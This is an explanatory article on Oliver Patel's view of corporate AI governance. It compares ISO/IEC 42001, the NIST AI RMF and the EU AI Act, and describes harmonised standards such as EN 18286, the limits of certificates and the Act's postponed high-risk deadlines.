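# Oliver Patel on ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and other standards in corporate AI governance

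## Who Oliver Patel is and where standards fit in his account of AI governance

Oliver Patel is Head of Enterprise AI Governance at AstraZeneca, a global pharmaceutical company with more than 95,000 employees. He also writes and teaches about how companies should govern AI. Enterprise AI governance means the policies, processes and controls that direct how an organisation builds, buys and uses AI. A control is a measure that reduces a risk or meets a requirement, such as a mandatory review before a system goes live.

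Companies rarely design their AI governance from scratch. They draw on laws, technical standards and published guidance, and someone has to work out which are mandatory and which are worth following anyway. Three documents come up often. The EU AI Act is a law. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI RMF) is voluntary guidance. Patel recommends attention to all three, though his public remarks on standards are brief and leave much to infer.

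### Career

Patel came to AI governance through philosophy and data protection. In *AI Governance in Pharma with Oliver Patel*, an episode of the podcast AI Unscripted, he said he did a master's degree in philosophy and public policy at the London School of Economics, with modules in bioethics and the philosophy of mind, and then spent several years researching data privacy and public policy at University College London. He said AI ethics was an academic interest at the time and hardly a job.

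He then worked for the UK government as Head of Inbound Data Flows, leading work on the data adequacy agreements between the EU and the UK after Brexit. Adequacy is the European Commission's finding that another country protects personal data well enough for the data to move there without extra safeguards. This work has something in common with the standards questions that companies now face, since both require someone to judge whether complying with one set of rules is good enough for the purposes of another.

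Patel was also Director of Public Policy at Holistic AI, an AI risk management company, according to the biography on the OECD's *Oliver Patel* page. He joined AstraZeneca at the start of 2023 to run its AI governance function. The biography describes the job as building the "policies, standards and processes" for responsible AI in line with global regulation. "Standards" there almost certainly means the company's own internal rules. In corporate governance, the word can mean either such rules or documents from bodies such as ISO, so readers of Patel's material have to check each time which he means.

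Outside AstraZeneca, he sits on the expert group on AI risk and accountability at the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy economies. He also teaches for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), which runs a certification for people who work in AI governance. It certifies an individual's knowledge, unlike the company certification discussed below. IAPP's *Oliver Patel, AIGP, CIPP/E*, a speaker profile, lists two conference sessions from 2024 on building a governance programme for the AI Act. By 2026 he had taught about fifteen cohorts of the association's students.

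### Ethics, responsible AI and governance

The fullest public statement of Patel's framework is a set of slides for a keynote to information managers on 28 April 2026. In *Frontier Challenges in Enterprise AI Governance*, Patel (2026) separates three terms that companies often use interchangeably. AI ethics is the foundation, the attempt to determine the right thing to do, and people may use different moral theories to decide. Responsible AI is a specific set of principles, such as fairness, transparency and accountability, that advance ethical outcomes if people follow them. AI governance is "the operational layer", which applies those principles and risk management through an organisation's policies and processes and in individual systems and models.

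A tool that ranks job applicants illustrates the difference between ethics, responsible AI and governance. Whether software should rank people for work at all is an ethical question. A company that promises to treat applicants fairly and to tell them it uses the tool has adopted principles of responsible AI. Governance begins when somebody has to test whether the tool rejects one group more often than another, record the result, and decide who has the authority to stop the release.

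Standards can help mostly with that operational work. ISO/IEC 42001 is almost entirely operational, because it deals with how an organisation runs its AI activities and leaves the organisation to set its own objectives. The OECD's AI Principles, by contrast, are principles of responsible AI. The NIST AI RMF covers both, with a list of qualities that trustworthy AI should have and a set of activities for achieving them. The distinction does not sort the documents neatly, but it guards against the common mistake of treating good procedures as proof of good aims, since a company could run an orderly review process based on a thin idea of fairness.

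Law://WhatsNext's *AI Governance* summarises a 2026 conversation in which Patel objected to people calling ethical principles "compliance theatre". He argued that such documents shape behaviour across a very large workforce more than their critics allow. He also insisted that governance is change management. A committee cannot review every use of AI when any employee can set one up in seconds, so most of the work has to go into education. On Patel's account, this limits what any standard can do for a company, since a standard can require training but cannot make staff care about it.

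### Four kinds of document

A company that sets out to govern AI meets documents with very different force, and the names are little help in telling them apart.

Binding law is the simplest case. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the AI Act in 2024 on a proposal from the European Commission. It applies to companies outside Europe if they supply AI systems to the EU market. A company that ignores it risks being fined or ordered to withdraw a system. The maximum fine for prohibited practices is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for most other breaches is €15 million or 3 per cent.

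The NIST AI RMF is a voluntary framework. NIST, an agency within the US Department of Commerce, developed it after Congress called for such a framework, took public comments on drafts and published the first version in January 2023. No regulator fines a company merely for not using it, and NIST does not certify anyone against it. The pressure to use it is commercial. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs*, customers, regulators and investors have begun asking for proof of responsible AI, and increasingly expect that proof to be based on recognised frameworks such as the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. The Alliance is an industry association that runs its own assurance programme, so it stands to benefit from such demand. The claim is still plausible, because large buyers already ask suppliers similar questions about information security.

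ISO/IEC 42001 is also voluntary, but a company can get a certificate for it. It is a management system standard, so it sets requirements for how an organisation runs a field of activity, not for how a given product performs. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission publish it jointly, and experts from national standards bodies draft it. Certification is written confirmation from an independent auditor that an organisation meets the requirements within a stated scope. A company that ignores the standard breaks no law, but it may lose a contract if a customer insists on a certificate.

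In *Advancing Responsible AI for Enterprise Customers (Oracle ISO/IEC 42001 Certification)*, Menhinick and Faini (2026) announced that the software company Oracle had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification for its portfolio of AI services. They added that people widely expect the standard to become the baseline for managing AI, though Oracle had just invested in it. The certificate covers how Oracle manages those services, and a customer cannot use it to find out how often a particular model makes mistakes.

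Harmonised standards are the hardest of the four to place, because they are voluntary but have a legal effect. European standards organisations write them at the request of the European Commission to support a particular EU law. For the AI Act, these organisations are CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies. They opened one draft, prEN 18286 on quality management systems, to public comment in October 2025. If a product meets a harmonised standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, it is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. This is called the presumption of conformity. A company can comply with the law without following the standard, but it then gives up this presumption and has to show by other means that its product meets the requirements.

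How much a "voluntary" document binds a company therefore varies. Ignoring the NIST AI RMF may have few consequences, whereas ignoring a harmonised standard can make a company's legal case harder to make. A private contract can also oblige the supplier who signs it to follow any of these documents.

### The three key frameworks

In the April 2026 keynote, Patel gave one slide to twelve national and EU laws and another to twelve "AI Governance Frameworks and Standards", and described both lists as non-exhaustive. Half of the second list comes from intergovernmental bodies:

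- two OECD documents, the AI Principles and a framework for classifying AI systems
- UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics
- a UN General Assembly resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- the G7's Hiroshima AI Process policy framework
- the Council of Europe's convention on AI

These are mainly for governments. Unlike the others, the convention is a treaty and binds the states that ratify it.

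The other half is closer to a company's daily work. Besides ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI RMF, it includes ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on managing AI risk but offers no certificate. IEEE 7000, from the engineers' professional association, sets out a process for dealing with ethical concerns during system design. Singapore's AI Verify is a framework for testing traditional and generative AI, so it focuses more on how systems behave than on how organisations work. China's GB/T 45654 contains basic safety requirements for generative AI services. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but a company offering such a service in China would be unwise to treat it as optional, because the authorities there supervise generative AI closely.

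Patel then singled out "3 Key AI Governance Frameworks": the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, which are voluntary, and the EU AI Act, which is law. His earlier slides had listed the AI Act under laws and the other two under frameworks. Grouping all three as frameworks is convenient in a talk, but it blurs the difference a company needs to settle first, between what is optional and what an authority can punish it for not doing.

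On the slide, Patel briefly summarises the NIST AI RMF by its four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and seven attributes of trustworthy AI, and the AI Act by its risk categories. The Act's detailed requirements attach to one of these categories, high-risk AI systems, which includes many recruitment tools. Patel writes that ISO/IEC 42001 provides the "operating system" for compliance in AI governance and that it "recommends" an organisation-wide framework. "Recommends" is a little loose, because the core of the standard consists of requirements, though they apply only to an organisation that has decided to claim conformity with it.

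Patel gives no reason on the slide for choosing these three. He probably chose them because they do different jobs. The AI Act creates duties, the NIST AI RMF supplies a free and detailed vocabulary for risk, and ISO/IEC 42001 gives a company something that an outsider can audit. All three also apply across industries. The selection is Western and includes nothing from China, although four of the twelve laws on the earlier slide are Chinese. Neither of the longer lists includes a harmonised standard, although such standards are meant to connect the technical documents with the law.

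### How far the public record goes

Patel marked the keynote slides as personal views and not legal advice. The slides show what he tells other professionals, but they do not establish that AstraZeneca follows ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST AI RMF, or that it holds a certificate. The IAPP profile describes the company's governance framework as aligned to global AI regulations and mentions no external standard.

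In one interview, the host of AI Unscripted asked Patel whether he used specific frameworks or best practices to reconcile compliance with innovation. Patel described AstraZeneca's own arrangements. The company published ethics principles in 2021 and puts them into practice through internal policies, risk assessments, a record of AI activities across the organisation, the tracking of new regulation, and staff training, which he called the most important part. He named neither ISO nor NIST. Coconote's *AI Governance in Pharma with Oliver Patel* (2025), a set of notes on the episode, is dated February 2025, more than a year after ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework came out. One spoken answer is weak evidence of his views on standards, and he may have thought standard numbers unsuitable for a broadcast.

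Still, it fits the keynote, where Patel advised companies to "build bespoke" and tailor their governance to eight factors, including culture, risk tolerance, jurisdictions and the relevant laws. He also warned there that AI governance "does not mean governing all AI". Patel most likely treats external standards as material from which a company assembles its own programme, which by 2026 he was presenting as ten pillars. Catie Sheret, General Counsel at Cambridge University Press & Assessment, expressed this view more explicitly in the Law://WhatsNext conversation. She said that documents such as ISO/IEC 42001 provide a skeleton, and that each organisation has to work out what AI ethics means in its own case.

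Patel's newsletter, also called Enterprise AI Governance, is the most regular source of his advice. Reletter's *Enterprise AI Governance*, a directory entry from mid-2026, recorded 46 issues. Two of the five most recent covered the proposed amendments to the AI Act that led to the Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 regulation that postponed the Act's high-risk duties. Another collected twelve templates and toolkits for AI risk assessment. None of the five had ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST AI RMF in its title, so at least in those issues, Patel gave changes in the law and practical tools priority over the standards.

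Patel's book, *Fundamentals of AI Governance*, may cover standards at greater length. GRC World Forums' *Oliver Patel*, a promotional page for a November 2025 keynote, described it as a visual guide that draws on eighteen months of research. The April 2026 slides announced a global launch for September, and a speaker profile from the research and advisory firm ISG gave the same month and called the book forthcoming. As of early December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether the book came out on schedule or how much space its contents page gives to standards.

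## What ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI RMF ask of a company

In the April 2026 slides, Patel divides ISO/IEC 42001, which he calls an "operating system" for compliance, into six themes: leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. He calls the four functions of the NIST AI RMF "continuous and adaptive" and lists the seven attributes of trustworthy AI they aim for.

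Both descriptions mostly match the documents. The six ISO themes are the exact titles of clauses 5 to 10, but the requirements start at clause 4, as shown in the contents list of the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), India's identical edition of the standard. Clause 4 covers the organisation's context and the scope of its management system. Patel probably left it out to keep the slide short, but a company uses this clause to decide which of its AI activities the other six apply to.

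Patel also describes the ISO framework as organisation-wide. A company can apply it that way, but the standard's definitions also allow it to cover only part of a larger organisation, in which case "top management" means whoever directs that part. A multinational could therefore seek certification for one division on the authority of that division's head.

### ISO/IEC 42001 step by step

The standard's requirements take up about twelve pages, and annexes of controls and guidance fill about thirty more. The clause numbers and titles match those of ISO's other management system standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. A company already certified to ISO/IEC 27001 will find the process familiar, and Menhinick and Faini point out that it can reuse policies, audit programmes and document templates.

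A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, starts by working out what affects its use of AI, including relevant laws, and who has an interest in that use, such as employers and applicants. It then writes down the scope of the management system. Its top management issues an AI policy and assigns responsibilities.

The company then carries out an AI risk assessment. ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad. The company sets criteria for the risks it will accept, identifies what could go wrong, and estimates how likely and how serious each problem would be. It also carries out an AI system impact assessment, which looks at the consequences for individuals, groups and society. The two assessments can reach different conclusions. An unfair ranking might seriously harm applicants but have little effect on the seller, since applicants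 seldom find out why they were rejected. The standard requires the company to take the impact assessment into account when it assesses risk.

The company then chooses controls to deal with the risks. Annex A of the standard has a reference list of controls. Mohandas, writing for the cybersecurity network WiCyS, counts 38 of them under nine objectives. They cover areas such as data, suppliers, the life cycle of an AI system and the information users receive. The company has to compare its choices with this list to check that it hasn't missed any necessary controls. It does not have to adopt all 38, and it can add controls of its own.

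The statement of applicability records which controls the company has chosen and why. If the company leaves a control out, it has to give the reason, according to Splunk's *What Is ISO 42001 for AI?*, a software vendor's guide. Readers can therefore see what the company decided against.

The remaining requirements cover running the system and checking it. The company trains staff, keeps records and repeats its assessments at planned intervals or when something important changes. Internal auditors, who should not audit their own work, check whether people follow the company's rules and whether those rules meet the standard. Top management reviews the results. When someone finds a nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet a requirement, the company must correct it and deal with the cause.

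A company can do all of this without a certificate. If it wants one, it hires a certification body, since ISO does not certify anyone itself. In the first stage of the audit, the auditor reviews the documents and judges whether the company is ready. In the second, the auditor interviews staff and samples records to see whether the system works as the documents describe. According to *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (AI Management System)*, an unsigned reference entry, the certificate then runs on a three-year cycle with annual surveillance audits. This matches normal practice for ISO management system certificates. Surveillance audits are smaller checks that the company has kept the system going.

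### The NIST AI RMF in four functions

Patel's seven attributes match those in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). Put plainly, a trustworthy system should:

- do its intended job accurately and consistently
- avoid endangering people
- withstand attacks and recover from failures
- have people who answer for it and are open about how they use it
- produce results that people can explain and make sense of
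- protect personal privacy
- treat people fairly, with harmful bias under control

These qualities can conflict. For instance, a detailed explanation of why one applicant ranked below another might reveal personal data about the higher-ranked one. NIST does not rank the qualities by importance, and leaves managers to settle such trade-offs based on their own measurements.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the four functions into categories and 72 subcategories, most of them worded as outcomes the organisation should achieve. One task from each function gives a fair idea of the subcategories.

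The Govern function covers rules, responsibilities and culture across the organisation. It includes keeping an AI inventory, a register of the AI systems the company builds, buys and uses. NIST intends Govern to run through the other three functions.

Map is about context. The seller of the ranking tool would write down who will use it, for what kinds of job, and what they cannot learn from its output. The company should then know enough to make what NIST calls a "go/no-go decision" on whether to build or deploy the system.

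Under Measure, the company would test the tool for bias. NIST recommends testing before deployment and regularly during use. It also asks organisations to document the risks they cannot or will not measure, so that gaps in the testing are visible.

Under Manage, the company acts on what it has learned. If the tests show that the tool puts older applicants at a disadvantage, the company might recalibrate it, restrict its use or withdraw it. Manage also includes making clear who has the authority to switch the tool off.

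Patel's word "continuous" is accurate, because NIST expects organisations to repeat this work throughout a system's life. But NIST states that the actions are not a checklist, and a company may carry out the functions in any order or use only some of the subcategories.

Under both documents, the company also decides how much risk is acceptable. One subcategory under the NIST framework's Measure function calls for a system to be safe and its remaining risk not to exceed the company's own risk tolerance, and under ISO/IEC 42001 the company sets its own risk criteria. Neither document specifies an error rate or level of bias above which a company must not release a system.

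In July 2024, NIST published a profile with more specific guidance on generative AI. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the front page of its online resource centre, explains that a profile applies the framework's functions and subcategories to a particular setting or use. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, another unsigned summary, lists the twelve risks the generative AI profile covers. They include confabulation (confident but false output), breaches of data privacy, and access to information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A company that uses a chatbot to draft job adverts would worry mostly about false statements and bias, and could reasonably skip the material on weapons.

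### What NIST changed in 2025 and 2026

Companies that consult the framework now still use the January 2023 text. On 23 July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In August 2026 NIST's resource centre still carried a notice that a revision was in progress, with no publication date.

Under the instruction, the Govern category that gives priority to workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility will very likely change or disappear. It is less clear what will happen to the Measure subcategory on the environmental impact of AI models, because the plan refers specifically to climate change. The subcategory on fairness and bias may stay, since it uses none of the terms the plan lists. A company that has copied any of this into its own policies can keep it whatever NIST decides,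 because the framework is voluntary.

Some vendors are describing version 1.1 of the framework before NIST has published it. *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a March post on a website about risk templates, is billed in its title as an explanation of what is changing in version 1.1, but the text says that no such version has come out as a single document. Until NIST publishes one, claims about what version 1.1 requires are guesses.

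NIST has worked more on documents related to the framework than on the framework itself. In April 2026 it announced a profile for operators of critical infrastructure, but its *Concept Note* only launches the work and invites people to join a group that will comment on it. In July NIST released draft templates for the documentation that companies publish about their AI. The draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), covers AI and security. It belongs to NIST's separate Cybersecurity Framework, though it is easy to mistake for part of the AI RMF.

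On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in their official communications. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that the order covers the same technologies as before and does not require anyone to rewrite existing documents. NIST retitled its web page on the subject within a day or so, but the page, now called *Super intelligence* (2017), still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

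### How the two compare

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST AI RMF |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Available from independent certification bodies | None |
| Unit of analysis | The organisation, or the part of it within scope | The organisation under Govern, often a single AI system under the other functions |
| Level of detail | About twelve pages of requirements, with 38 reference controls | 72 subcategories, with suggested actions in an online Playbook |
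| Cost | The price of the text, staff time and any audit fees | Free text, but staff time |

The row on units of analysis is slightly simplified, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an impact assessment of AI systems. Still, a certificate applies to the management system as a whole, and the NIST framework covers the questions a team might ask about one product in more detail.

The ISO text costs very little compared with the staff time. Certification bodies generally charge more to audit something larger or more complex, which gives companies a financial reason to certify less of what they do.

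Wolters Kluwer, which sells audit software, recommends ISO/IEC 42001 to organisations that need a formal, certifiable system and the NIST AI RMF to those that want flexibility (*Key differences between ISO 42001 and NIST AI RMF*, 2026). The advice is sensible, but the article wrongly lists certification among the standard's requirements. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, correctly states in a 2025 blog post that following the standard without getting certified may be enough, depending on how much risk the business will accept.

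A company can use ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI RMF together. The introduction to ISO/IEC 42001 gives no specific guidance on management processes and lets organisations use "generally accepted frameworks" for work such as risk management. The NIST AI RMF fits that description well.

### Certificates, customers and the business case

A reliable total of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates is hard to find, so the evidence on uptake comes from company announcements and surveys. Oracle's March 2026 announcement is one of the better documented. The company's auditor was Schellman Compliance, which the ANSI National Accreditation Board has accredited for such work. Accreditation matters because anyone can issue a certificate, but an accredited auditor has at least had to satisfy an outside body that it is competent and impartial.

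Survey evidence suggests wider interest. An ISACA article cites a 2025 benchmark report by the Cloud Security Alliance in which 76 per cent of organisations planned to pursue frameworks like ISO/IEC 42001 soon. That figure does not support the article's conclusion that the standard is becoming the norm, because it records only intentions, and "frameworks like" could include companies that plan to consult the NIST AI RMF without ever hiring an auditor.

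The evidence that customers demand a certificate is even weaker. ISACA wrote in 2025 that such demands were starting to pass down supply chains through contracts. Neither ISACA nor Oracle names a buyer that insists on ISO/IEC 42001, and both stand to gain if companies believe that buyers do. A supplier deciding whether to pay for an audit would learn more by asking its ten largest customers whether they require a certificate.

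Customer demand is part of Patel's case for AI governance, although he does not mention certification. One of his slides sets out the business case under the words "Defence" and "Offence", with items including risk mitigation, legal compliance, innovating with confidence and "trust as a differentiator". The first two are defensive. Trust can protect a company's reputation, but as a differentiator it should also win business from competitors whom customers trust less.

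Patel backs this up with surveys by two consultancies. In McKinsey's, companies name greater consumer trust and a better brand reputation among the main results of investing in AI governance. In PwC's, 58 per cent of executives say responsible AI improves the return on AI investments. The respondents have often approved the spending themselves, and their opinions do not show that governance caused the returns. Oracle also associates ISO/IEC 42001 with customer loyalty and revenue growth, which it calls measurable, but it gives no figures.

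A certificate could still help a supplier show that it can be trusted when a buyer has no time to inspect its processes. But it sets a company apart only while competitors lack one. If ISO/IEC 42001 becomes the baseline, as Oracle expects, the certificate will move from offence to defence in Patel's terms, because suppliers will need it to be considered but will gain little extra from having it.

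### What a certificate leaves open

James Kavanagh, who led AI governance at Amazon Web Services and Microsoft and now runs training courses in it, thinks companies and their customers read too much into certification. *You Achieved ISO42001 Certification. Welcome to the Start Line* (Kavanagh, 2026) accepts that a certificate is a real achievement, because it shows that an organisation has policies, processes and people with assigned roles. But he argues that it reveals "almost nothing about whether any specific AI system is actually behaving safely". He regards ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST AI RMF and even the EU AI Act as inputs to governance, and wants companies to judge themselves by outcomes.

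His remedy is the safety case, which comes from offshore energy and other safety-critical industries. For each system, the company should be able to make a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a specific context. For the ranking tool, the company would have to say which employers will use it and for which jobs, what harm it might do to applicants, and which test results show that the risk is low enough, not just that it tests its products for bias.

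Defenders of the standard reasonably reply that a company can build such testing into its management system. Annex A already includes controls on verifying a system and monitoring it in operation. The company could add a control that forbids release without a safety case, and its internal auditors could check that nobody had bypassed it. NIST is also developing help with the tests themselves. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that in August 2026 NIST published a draft four-stage method for designing evaluations to suit an organisation's own objectives. Patel's slides also treat testing as work to do on each system, and his diagram of the AI life cycle has a separate stage for checking whether the system works and is safe.

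A careful company can use ISO/IEC 42001 to make its systems safer, but a customer who sees only the certificate cannot tell whether the company is careful.

Suppose the seller of the ranking tool also runs a customer service chatbot and obtains a certificate that covers only the chatbot team. A hospital that wants to buy the ranking tool sees the certificate on the seller's website and feels reassured. The certificate is genuine, and the auditor did nothing wrong, but nobody from outside has examined how the company manages the ranking tool.

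If the company widens the scope to include the ranking tool, the hospital is better off, because an auditor can then ask for the impact assessment and check that the company ran the bias tests it had planned. But the company still chooses the pass mark. If its rules allowed release even when the tool shortlisted women half as often as equally qualified men, an auditor could object that this contradicted the company's AI policy or its legal duties. The standard itself sets no figure that the tool would fail to meet, so Kavanagh is right on this point even with the wider scope.

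Oracle's certificate has a much broader scope and covers its portfolio of AI services. Menhinick and Faini write that customers who use those services "inherit" parts of the management system, such as its risk assessment methods and monitoring. An employer that used one of the services to rank applicants would benefit from that work, but Oracle cannot know in advance how the rankings will affect that employer's applicants, so the employer would have to test that itself. Before buying, it should ask for the exact scope of the certificate, the statement of applicability, and the test results for the version of the system it will use.

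## Harmonised standards under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act relies on harmonised standards and gives no special standing to an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Companies that sell high-risk AI have been waiting for the harmonised standards since 2023.

### From legal requirement to presumption of conformity

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act if it is part of a product that other EU laws already regulate, such as a medical device, or if it has one of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Recruitment is on that list, so a tool for ranking job applicants is high-risk.

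Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for such a system, covering risk management, data quality, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider has most of the duties. It develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system professionally and has fewer duties. The company that sells the ranking tool is a provider, and an employer that buys it is a deployer.

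Article 17 also requires the provider to run a quality management system. The system must include written procedures for areas such as design, testing, data management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents, and it must set out the responsibilities of staff.

These provisions are general. For example, the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no figure for a tool that ranks applicants and no method for measuring its accuracy. Lawmakers left such details to standards.

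On 22 May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The two organisations gave the drafting to a joint committee, JTC 21, whose experts come largely through national standards bodies. When a draft is ready, the national bodies put it out for public comment, a stage called the enquiry. A draft has the prefix "prEN", which changes to "EN" when the standard is finished.

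A finished standard has no special legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal. The citation creates the presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission submits a standard for citation only after reviewing whether it accurately reflects the law.

The European Union's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (2024) applies the presumption of conformity only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". A provider that follows a standard on data quality is therefore not presumed to meet the requirements on human oversight. An authority can also show that a product breaks the law even if its provider followed the standard.

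For high-risk systems, the 2024 wording of Article 40 applies the presumption to Section 2 of the relevant chapter, which contains the product requirements. Article 17 is in Section 3, so on a literal reading, a standard on quality management would give a provider no presumption that it meets that article. The Commission asked for such a standard anyway, and an authority would probably give it a lot of weight, but a provider's lawyers should check what the citation and the amended Act cover.

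### Complying without a harmonised standard

A provider that chooses not to use a harmonised standard must describe in its technical documentation how it meets each requirement. The seller of the ranking tool would explain how it tested for accuracy and bias, why it considers the results good enough, and which other standards it used. Records from an ISO/IEC 42001 system could go into the documentation as evidence.

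The provider of a recruitment tool carries out its own conformity assessment whether or not it uses harmonised standards. The provider of a biometric system, such as one that identifies people by their faces, may do the same if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. Otherwise, it generally has to use a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to check products.

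Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver standards that don't adequately address fundamental rights. The Commission must also expect that no suitable standard will be cited within a reasonable time. Common specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

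CEN and CENELEC missed two deadlines, and Article 41 appears to be meant for such delays, since it lets the Commission adopt common specifications itself. In July 2026, however, EU lawmakers still listed common specifications among the compliance aids that were delayed. The Commission probably hesitated because it would have needed mostly the same experts as JTC 21, and because a competing text might have delayed the committee even further.

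### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not become the EU standard

JTC 21 wrote a new standard for Article 17 of the Act, first as prEN 18286 and now as EN 18286, instead of adopting ISO/IEC 42001. In January 2024, a month after ISO/IEC 42001 came out, some commentators had reasonably expected it to become a harmonised standard. European bodies often adopt ISO standards, and makers of medical devices already use one for quality management under EU law.

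The main reason for a separate standard is that ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act deal with different risks. ISO/IEC 42001 mainly covers risk to the organisation's own aims. The AI Act defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, and covers harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 reduces this difference, but the company still decides how much weight to give the assessment.

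CMS, an international law firm, noted that the draft of EN 18286 similarly redefines "quality". The word has much to do with satisfying customers in ordinary quality management, but in the draft it means complying with the regulation and protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. A tool that quickly produces a shortlist might delight an employer and still be of poor quality in this sense.

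ISO/IEC 42001 also differs from Article 17 in focusing on the organisation rather than the product. A company chooses the scope of its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but it cannot leave a high-risk product out of its duties under Article 17. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter post about the draft, Smith points out that the quality system must also connect with each product's technical documentation. An assessor should be able to trace the company's general procedure for bias testing to the results for the version of the tool on sale.

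The draft applied to providers of any size, wherever they are based. They could build its requirements into an existing quality system, such as one for medical devices, if they added all the new controls. The 2026 amendments also extend a simplified way of meeting Article 17 to all small and medium-sized companies. The Act had reserved it for the very smallest.

Work on ISO/IEC 42001 can still be useful. The contents list published by DIN, Germany's national standards body, shows that the draft had an annex mapping it to ISO/IEC 42001. The annex is informative, meaning it offers guidance but sets no requirements. A certified company could use the annex to find procedures worth keeping, but the mapping gives the certificate no legal effect.

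### One standard finished, the rest in progress

EN 18286 is the only standard so far to have completed the process. JTC 21 got approval to start work on it in October 2024, and the enquiry opened on 30 October 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* dates the final text's approval to June 2026.

EN 18286 came out in July, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced, "This standard changes everything." The standard had little legal effect at that point because the Commission had not yet cited it. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records that the Commission did so on 14 October 2026, in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

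The other standards were still in development on 21 October, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated by its research service. No second citation had been reported by early December. So a provider now has a cited standard for how it organises its work, but none for the accuracy, data or human oversight of its product.

The risk management standard is behind EN 18286 and still a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), or prEN 18228, went to enquiry in May 2026. EN 18286 took nearly a year from the start of its enquiry to citation. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the risk management standard in about April or May 2027, some seven months before the first high-risk duties apply. This estimate is rough because national bodies may well disagree more about acceptable risk than about management procedures.

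The original deadline for the standards was April 2025. The Commission updated its request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, but CEN and CENELEC missed that too. The Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre, had already reported in October 2024 that progress was slow. Committee members often struggled to agree on which new standards the Act needed and what each should cover.

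In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to speed up the work. According to CMS, it cut the number of stages before publication and let a smaller group finish the most delayed drafts. Several members of the technical committee warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. The worry was fair, because a standard's authority depends largely on consensus, but companies also needed a text before the law applied to them.

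There is no harmonised standard for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested one. The Commission points providers of these models to a code of practice. Following the code is useful evidence of compliance but does not bring a presumption of conformity.

### How late standards moved the deadline

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. By late 2025 it was clear that companies would have few, if any, harmonised standards by that date.

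The Commission responded on 19 November 2025 by proposing that the duties apply only after it had confirmed that standards or other adequate support were available. Companies would then have had six months to comply for the uses listed in Annex III and twelve months for AI in regulated products. Even without such support, the duties would have applied on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

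This would have spared companies from having to comply before they knew what good compliance involved. But it would have made the date depend on committees and a Commission decision, and companies might have had only six months' notice. The Council and Parliament preferred fixed dates, and the Commission's two outer limits became the deadlines.

The result was the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose, name the "delayed preparation of standards" as a cause of heavier compliance costs than lawmakers had expected. They also blame the late appointment of national authorities. The dates are now:

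| High-risk AI system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products regulated under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, only six days before the old deadline. Companies that had held off preparing for August turned out to be right.

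Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but they leave companies with the risk that the standards will be late again. The recitals call on the Commission to have standards and guidance ready "in due time", but they do not postpone anyone's duties if it fails. The seller of the ranking tool would therefore be unwise to wait for the risk management standard. Much of the work, such as collecting test data and finding out who might be harmed, will be necessary whatever the final standard requires.

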